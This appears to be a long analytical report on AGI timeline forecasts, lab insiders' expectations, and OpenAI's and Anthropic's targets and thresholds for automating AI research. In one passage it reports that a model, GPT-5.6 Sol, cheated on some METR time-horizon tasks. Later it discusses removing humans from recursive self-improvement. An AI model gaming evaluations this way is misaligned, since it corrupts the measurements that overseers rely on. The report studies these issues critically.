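| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

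The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting revenue figure, which was several months old. But many forecasters expected revenue to triple at most, and tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

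Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench, which test machine learning and coding, contained the result, compared with 58% of the ranges for revenue. Participants were therefore overconfident about revenue and slightly too cautious about the two benchmarks.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but some forecasts were far off. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before this gave a median well below the final score, while those who answered afterwards went slightly too high. An Epoch AI analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. This was too optimistic, and he later admitted that he had read too much into o3. But by September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6%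 on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the research benchmarks. Those who expected HLMI later had a mean score of 0.059, against −0.014 for the others, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap between the means at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

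This result doesn't show how well confident sceptics would have done. Half the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Most of the "long" group would count as having short timelines in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the average date was 2047. The AI Digest recruited participants through its newsletter and X account, which probably reached few people who expect AGI after 2060.

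### Time horizons in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a forecast in spring 2026 that is easier to score. Experts expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, and the public expected 3. METR's May result for Mythos was already above the public's forecast and nearly equal to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

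By November the panel's forecasts were almost certainly too low. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the working-week figure, but METR's headline numbers normally use 50%. In Greenblatt's extrapolations, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, and the ratio was similar for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. A 40-hour horizon at 50% therefore suggests seven or eight hours at 80%. That would be about twice what the experts and superforecasters expected, and close to the eight hours that the median expert had expected in 2030.

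People who extended the recent trend did better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, and a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the leading model's horizon would have reached about 25 hours by Astra's release in September. At the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024, it would have reached about 50 hours. The panel's forecast implied a pace close to METR's average since 2019, so its members seem to have assumed the recent acceleration wouldn't last.

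Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on the human brain, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The November figure of about 40 hours suggests that her first forecast was too low and her revised one too high, though METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind.

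*AI 2027*, by contrast, was too early on this measure. Its fastest curve had AI reaching four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August 2025 (*tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025), and the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

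METR's measurements have also become much less precise. Its old set of 228 tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. In June 2026 METR declined to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

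ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that different ways of handling the human data change doubling times by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could matter a lot to someone deciding whether AI can do a week's work, but it matters less for scoring the panel, because the members were forecasting METR's published number and had seen earlier figures from the same method.

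*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the length of tasks AI could complete from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the fast growth since 2023 came from this easier range, so forecasters had a sensible reason to expect a slowdown, but growth stayed fast after AI had passed it.

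### Early insiders and late outsiders

In the predictions reviewed here, insiders mostly expected advances too early, while outsiders mostly expected them too late. Musk, Amodei and Altman all gave dates that proved too early, and Anthropic's forecast probably will too. Outsiders underestimated revenue, hacking ability, time horizons and the effect of AI on AI research. The main exceptions are *AI 2027* and the overestimate on SWE-bench.

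But the two groups made different kinds of predictions. Insiders mostly made sweeping claims, such as AI smarter than anyone, while outsiders gave numbers for benchmarks and revenue. Progress can easily beat the outsiders' numbers and still fall short of the insiders' claims. The size of the errors also matters. Amodei and Altman seem to have been early by months rather than many years, while Musk's prediction is at least a year overdue.

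All this is weak evidence about AGI dates. Suppose somebody starts 2027 trusting Anthropic's and Redwood Research's forecasts equally, with Anthropic giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by July and Redwood Research giving it 6%. If it hasn't arrived by then, they should be only about 65% confident in Redwood Research's forecast, because a 50% forecast fails half the time (0.94 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.65). If it has arrived, the evidence is stronger, and they should be about 89% confident in Anthropic's.

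Scores on short-range forecasts are even less informative when forecasters agree about the near future but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard, so someone with his view and Lifland could both predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

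Data from inside the labs suggest that benchmarks do leave out a lot. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts general capability scores into METR's units and estimates the frontier horizon at 80% reliability in September at 26.7 hours, much higher than the seven or eight hours suggested above. On real tasks, the horizon was 133 times shorter at OpenAI and 177 times shorter at Google, or about 12 and nine minutes.

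Naam overstates the gap if his starting figure is too high, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If 15% of them were impossible, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But even with a starting figure of seven hours, the gap is more than thirtyfold. A forecaster could have predicted METR's chart perfectly and still been badly wrong about how much of an engineer's daily work AI could take over.

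## Why people in the labs expect AGI sooner

Lab staff run into the gap between benchmarks and real work every day, yet most still seem to expect AGI earlier than outside experts do. They may know something outsiders don't. But they may also have expected AGI soon before they joined, stand to gain from forecasting early dates, or have absorbed their colleagues' views. Outsiders should move their own forecasts towards the staff's if the staff know more, but have no reason to if the staff took the job because they already believed AGI was near.

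### What insiders see first

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. No internal model yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

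Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to estimate how far ahead such access puts people. In *How useful is the information you get*, written in spring 2026, he guessed that a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as knowing everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The lab staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He talks to lab researchers constantly, so a typical professor would be further behind. He was judging how useful the information was for making AI safe, not for predicting when AGI will arrive.

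The lead has sometimes been longer. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Competition then pushed the labs to release models faster. Shlegeris expected the lead to grow again if one company pulled ahead by using AI for its own research, and it may be growing now, judging by the unreleased models that Mills describes.

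Amodei's date is roughly twenty years earlier than the outside expert panel's, and even ten months' early access to models is a poor explanation for a gap that large. It could explain the gap only if the unreleased models settled some question that the public ones left open. But outsiders have usually seen each model within a year, and the gap remains.

Some insiders also gave early dates before they had any inside information. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg settled on 2028. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters work outside the labs, has reached dates as early as those of most lab leaders.

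If insiders do have better information, outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs as that information becomes public. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus moved away from the labs' dates and then only partly returned. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Metaculus users' date for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. By April 2026 it had come back to August 2032, 13 months later than where it began.

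One reason for the move was disappointment that reasoning models' new skill at mathematics and code mostly didn't carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his timeline, because it closed off one route to very fast progress. Inside information can therefore also lead people to expect AGI later.

The expert panel's views shifted in the direction the information explanation predicts, though its average forecast of AI's impact rose only slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute hasn't yet repeated its question about AGI dates, so it is unknown whether the panel's AGI forecast of 2050 has changed.

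The AI Futures Project's November update is a better test because its main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, which drew on internal evidence the public can't see. Outsiders learned what some of that evidence implied and moved their dates earlier. Tadepalli largely accepted the same report but didn't move nearly as far. Inside information seems useful, but people disagree about what it implies about AGI.

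Working at a lab may also cause people to miss some information. A reader of *How useful is the information you get* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

### Daily use

Someone who watches AI do a day's work in an hour may find it easy to imagine AGI in two years. Lab staff use the best models all day, so this could lead them to expect AGI sooner even if they had no inside information. If so, heavy users outside the labs should also expect it sooner.

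METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the *value* of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for *speed* was 3 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work is 3.9 times faster (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), but the website may be worth very little.

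METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value from AI of any group. Its researchers weakly favor the explanation that their colleagues know how badly people misjudge such gains. But those colleagues could also be overcorrecting, doing different kinds of work, or less free to switch to tasks that suit AI.

There are other reasons to doubt the high answers. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold took part.

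The survey gives only limited support to the idea that using AI daily leads people to expect AGI sooner. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. They therefore expected growth in this multiplier to slow from about 54% in the first year to 25% in the second. METR's staff fit the explanation even less well, because they reported the smallest gains, yet more than half of them in Jurkovic's poll expected AGI before the end of 2030.

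People elsewhere in the technology industry use the same public tools and often draw the opposite conclusion. Futurism's *Popping the Hype Bubble* reports the entrepreneur Anil Dash's impression that most people in technical jobs find language models useful but absurdly overhyped. Dash hadn't surveyed them, and he wrote in late 2025, just before coding agents improved sharply.

METR's doubts about self-reports date from a trial it ran in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by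 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Outside experts did worse. Economists and machine-learning experts both predicted a 38 to 39% saving. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier labs. Becker and colleagues don't report the lab staff's forecasts separately, but including them evidently didn't make the group's forecast accurate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and this time did not find a slowdown. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new recruits' by 4%, although both margins of error include no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

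In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial recalls also holding back important or daunting tasks in case random assignment ruled out using AI. The original 19% may therefore have slightly overstated how much AI slowed developers, even at the time. But the developers still misjudged their own speed, which is a reason for caution about forecasting AGI from how much faster lab staff feel, as one of the AI Futures Project's methods does.

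### Who joins and who stays

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work at a company that is trying to build it. Some lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. This alone could produce a large gap between forecasts inside and outside the labs.

Imagine 1,000 equally well-informed researchers who differ only in when they expect AGI. A lab offers all of them a job, and the sooner they expect AGI, the more likely they are to accept.

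| Expected date of AGI | Researchers | Share who accept | Lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 2032 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 2040 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 2050 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 2070 | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
| **Median** | **2040** | | **2032** |

The lab's median is eight years earlier than the profession's, though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. That median would be the same whether AGI was coming in 2030 or 2070. Departures can widen the gap. At first, 80 of the 125 staff (64%) expect AGI by 2032. If 30 of the other 45 lose interest and leave, the share rises to 84%, and to outsiders the staff seem to have become more convinced.

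AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in an old collection of predictions. The median prediction from people working specifically on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers also gave earlier dates than people outside the field, but those samples were tiny. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, because the people who gave earlier dates may also have known more.

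Newer evidence counts against the broad version of this argument, that optimists go into AI in general. If they did, computer scientists should expect faster progress than economists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. So if selection is at work, it probably happens when people choose an employer or a narrow specialty, rather than a field.

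OpenAI's staff vote, which Hao reported in 2020, fits the narrow version well. Half the lab thought AGI was likely by about 2035, when surveys of the wider field pointed to around 2060. ChatGPT was still more than two years away, and there was far less evidence of rapid progress, inside the lab or outside it. But the staff had all joined a small organisation whose stated purpose was to build AGI.

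### Are the dates marketing?

An AI company can raise more money if investors expect AGI soon. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay about 2.7 times as much for a payoff in three years as for the same payoff in ten (1.15⁷ ≈ 2.66). Early dates also help with hiring, since ambitious researchers would rather join a project that is about to succeed. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that companies make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Sceptics told Field and colleagues that labs answer to investors, who may reward the kind of exaggeration that reviewers punish in academic work. One start-up founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year.

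The dates don't seem to be only marketing, since the available evidence suggests that insiders sound no less confident in private. The lab researchers Field interviewed were anonymous, and most of them still saw a clear path to automated research. Mills's sources were also anonymous, and several complained that executives were out of touch with the dangers, or feared that those executives would put profits ahead of safety. Such criticisms are unlikely to have been meant as publicity.

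Leaders also say things that ought to discourage investors. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills reports that Amodei repeated the sentiment when Anthropic went public.

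But a warning can also be an advertisement, because a product that frightens its makers seems powerful. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who loudly warned that AGI was near, hoping to slow AI down, sped it up instead. If he is right, even a sincere warning helps the companies raise money.

Costly actions are therefore better evidence than words, though people also disagree about what those actions show. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026 but didn't release it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin called this "quite a costly" decision, arguing that the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests instead that Anthropic was building excitement before its share sale about a model that wasn't ready. It also objects that Wiblin never explains where his revenue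 figure comes from.

The objection to the revenue figure is fair. The idea that Mythos was mostly hype now looks weaker, because METR tested an early version that May and found that it could reliably complete tasks about twice as long as the previous record. That result doesn't show why Anthropic held the model back, and a company can have a real safety concern while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security, a step that slows development and attracts little publicity.

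The behavior of ordinary employees is further evidence that these forecasts are sincere. Some plan their savings, careers and families around AGI arriving early, which few people would do just to support a marketing campaign, since those plans will hurt them if they are wrong.

Money could still explain part of the gap without anybody lying. Founders who sincerely expect AGI soon probably make the most persuasive case to investors for spending billions on it now, so the companies that grow large enough to count as frontier labs would tend to be led by people who hold that view. Employees with shares also have a reason to find the optimistic arguments convincing. But METR's staff and the AI Futures Project's forecasters reach similar dates without a financial stake, so a stake can't be necessary for expecting AGI soon.

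### Colleagues and culture

People judge what is reasonable partly by what those around them think. Field and colleagues report that interviewees' coworkers tended to share their views, and that lab leaders bring up self-improving AI themselves and encourage staff to discuss it. Staff also rely on the same evidence. Interviewees in four of the 25 conversations mentioned the growth in AI's time horizon.

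People in the same lab see the same evidence and talk to each other, so their agreement is less informative than it looks. If the errors in 1,000 colleagues' forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as reliable as that of three independent people (1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). Nobody has measured the correlation at a lab, but if it is near 0.3, you would learn little more from polling the whole company than from asking a handful of its staff.

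*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes the stronger claim that working long hours at a for-profit company, among people on similar pay, harms independent judgement about safety. This is plausible, but only one critic's opinion. There is little sign that the labs punish dissent about AGI dates in particular. One researcher told Field that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join in the discussions at work.

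The clearest descriptions of social pressure come from universities, where it pushes people towards later dates. A PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism is part of the culture, and that people assume anyone who doesn't criticise doesn't know enough. A lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. Part of the gap may therefore exist because professors give, or sincerely believe in, later dates than they would in a different department.

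Location also seems to affect people's expectations. Interviewees who knew the Chinese AI research community reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, and a professor in China said companies there mostly wanted to use AI to make money. Chinese companies also train strong models, so building such models doesn't seem to be enough to make people share Silicon Valley's expectations. Only a few people made these comparisons, though, all in 2025.

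Moods also spread between the labs and the outsiders who follow them closely. 80,000 Hours thought the swing from urgency in early 2025 to relative calm that autumn had probably gone too far, and that the swing back in February 2026 was probably going too far as well. It attributed the second swing partly to "hype feeding on itself". The evidence since then has mostly supported the renewed urgency, but the state of the technology alone doesn't explain such wide swings in opinion within a year.

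### Telling the causes apart

Lab staff give early dates for AGI even when they are anonymous, and they act on them, so the dates aren't just a sales pitch. The dates also don't depend on secret models, because some insiders gave them before such models existed and some outsiders give them now.

Among ordinary staff, it is much harder to separate selection, information and the influence of colleagues. All three predict that a lab's employees will give earlier dates than other people, which is all that a single survey can show. Several signatories of Pacing the Frontier wrote that recent progress had shocked them, so at least some staff have changed their minds since joining. Nobody has published forecasts from the same people before and after they joined a lab, which would show how common this is. The causes predict different results for comparisons like these:

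| Comparison | If information causes the gap | If selection does | If colleagues do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recruits, against similar people who turned the job down | Similar dates | Recruits' dates are earlier from the first day | Similar dates |
| The same recruits a year later | Earlier, mainly for those who see unreleased models | Little change | Closer to their team's view, whatever they have seen |
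| People who have left | Keep the dates they left with | Had later dates before they left | Drift towards their new colleagues |

The second comparison would be the easiest to make. Labs keep some projects secret from most of their own staff, as Shlegeris notes, so every lab already has employees who work in the same place but have different levels of access. A company could compare their views by asking in its next staff survey when they expect AGI and which models they have used.

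## Dated targets for automated research and how labs plan by them

Lab leaders disagree about what would count as AGI, so they can't organise a company around its arrival, but they can organise one around automating their own research. OpenAI has publicly set targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it says it has achieved, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic watches for capability thresholds instead, and Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a comparable date.

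### Why labs date research instead of AGI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why AI research may be among the first kinds of work that companies fully automate. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, they can often measure whether a change worked, and the labs know their own workflows better than anyone else's. The first company to succeed would also gain a large advantage over its competitors. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the argument is probably close to the labs' thinking.

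An improved model can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. If this cycle of models improving their successors ran fast enough, AGI by most definitions might follow soon after automated research. A lab can also observe automated research internally, without assessing AI's effect on other work such as law or plumbing. After reading OpenAI's announcements in September, Willison (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

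### OpenAI's two targets

Altman announced both dates in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI later referred to the intern simply as a goal.

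OpenAI reorganised its research accordingly. In March 2026, Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that this system had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. The project combined OpenAI's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki described the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center".

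OpenAI also put far more computing power into running agents for its own researchers. It measured use by the amount of text its systems produced for staff. It found that the median in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times higher in engineering and 13 times higher in legal.

On 6 September 2026 the company announced in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The main evidence, all from August or earlier, was as follows:

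| Measure | OpenAI's result | Difficulty in interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Includes time agents spend on useless work |
| Agent use by the median researcher | More than $600 a day | Wasteful agents cost more |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day | Heavy users may not be the most productive |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since records began in January 2025 | Computing power also grew |
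| Requests to colleagues for technical help | Falling; one team stopped its help sessions | Covers troubleshooting, not new ideas |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours | More than half needed human intervention | Much shorter than "a few days" |
| High-level planning | Minimal share of agents' output | Leaves the choice of direction to people |

### What an agent-workday measures

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for a full working day adds four agent-workdays to the total, even if they throw away everything the agents produce. The 3.1 figure therefore measures effort, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as "more than three days of research output". Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that the figure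 doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It reports that about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked solution. If all of them ran throughout, they put in 110,000 eight-hour workdays. That total measures only working time, so it would have been the same if the agents had found nothing.

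Even if agents worked as well as people, tripling or quadrupling labour would speed up progress by a smaller factor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important for improving AI software. In this model, software improves at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. Adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday would make the workforce 4.1 times as large, so software would improve about twice as fast (√4.1 ≈ 2.0).

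On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace of software improvement would make overall progress only roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, because part of that progress comes from using more computing power for training. That estimate is probably too high, since many agents fail or need help. Cotra also points out that ten people on a team don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. Tadepalli's estimate was only 1.10 to 1.12, based on what OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep the latest models.

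The spending figures are more useful as evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes the plan. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile would cost $1.75 million. OpenAI pays less than that for the computing, but it could otherwise have sold some of it or used it for training. Spending this much suggests that the company believes agents help, though it could be wrong about how much.

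OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, with separate measures of inputs, process and outputs. Pistillo and colleagues report that by then agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for each human workday, up 84% in about three months. The figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) more closely reflect the quality of the work. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day.

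### Whether OpenAI built its intern

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, written the definition, made the measurements and graded itself. It also noted that the definition depends heavily on three qualifications: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the longest tasks take days, not months.

Taken literally, OpenAI's claim is probably true, because "can carry out" sets no minimum success rate and "under human direction" sets no limit on how much a person may help. It also has support from METR's November finding that the best models could finish about a working week of software work when a computer could check the result. But a manager who expected to leave the intern alone for three days and usually get a good result would be disappointed, since agents completed fewer than half of much shorter tasks unaided. Human interns need supervision too,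 but a company would probably not keep one who needed this much.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have shortened the tasks to fit what it had achieved, since Heaven's article in March already described the intern as doing work that would take a person a few days. But the article also called the intern "autonomous", while the September definition has a person directing it. This may only be a difference in wording, but how much the system can do alone is the most important thing to know about it.

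In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, meaning ones that reliably do what their developers intend. In an earlier statement, it had asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches such systems.

Under OpenAI's March 2028 target, people would still supervise the automated researcher, so it falls short of full self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that frontier companies expect to remove people from the process entirely between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI could meet its target and still be years from removing people from the process, or choose never to do so. But if the system worked well, OpenAI would soon have to decide whether to remove them, perhaps before solving the safety problem it describes.

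### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, ties requirements to conditions instead of dates. For example, the company must make its published risk reports more comprehensive when a model comes close enough to automating research. The policy therefore doesn't depend on a forecast, but someone still has to judge whether a model is close enough.

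Anthropic faced that decision in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had done too well on most of the usual tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

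METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 2% and 45% would have chosen the same option. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people, some after follow-up, put the chance below 50% and one person's view was unknown.

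Anthropic contacted only the five respondents whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result only toward lower risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording may have biased the result in the same direction, because the introduction called the survey one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge these abilities accurately, because its own trial had found that programmers misjudged how much AI helped them.

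METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1% chance". It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) explained that it considered the risk very low because of outside tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

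METR also objected to the threshold itself, which a better survey would not have resolved. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research might already be going dangerously fast. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for the pace of research. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI's work rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

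Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

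METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the condition of dramatically faster progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that condition.

Nobody can measure the speed of progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. METR spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic's policy. As Mowshowitz notes, METR compared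 recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much, which could be higher than the average over that period, so a doubling by METR's measure might not be one under the policy.

Anthropic also grades how much of its research AI does, on a six-level scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. This measure is closer to what people want to know than OpenAI's running time, because it describes who does the work. But Anthropic does the grading itself, and the 26% figure doesn't measure how valuable that work was.

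Google has disclosed less. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that AI is used, to varying degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or "research ideation". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, also relies on capability thresholds. Google has not published a date or figures like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether it is behind the other two companies or just discloses less.

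### Working backwards from March 2028

In December 2026 OpenAI has a little under 16 months until the end of March 2028. It hasn't specified how long a project the automated researcher must be able to complete, but three months, or about 500 working hours, seems a reasonable guess. If the intern's "few days" means 24 working hours, task length has to grow 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings. The targets are 18 months apart, so each doubling can take about 4.1 months.

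Pistillo and colleagues put the recent doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months, so OpenAI's target looks like an extension of the current trend with almost no allowance for delay. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, slightly later than OpenAI's target. If each doubling took six months, the same calculation would give November 2028. June 2027 is a useful halfway checkpoint, when AI should be able to handle projects of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A system could pass that test on programming projects and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

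Suppose the automated researcher needs one new large model. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. The illustrative schedule below allows three months for training and another three for refinement and testing. OpenAI's own plan may be quite different.

| Date | Decision or checkpoint | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Order most of the chips and data-centre space | Manufacturing and construction can take years |
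| Early 2027 | Decide what evidence of safety the new model will need | Researchers need time to develop the tests |
| Spring 2027 | Finish most of the hiring | New staff need months to become useful |
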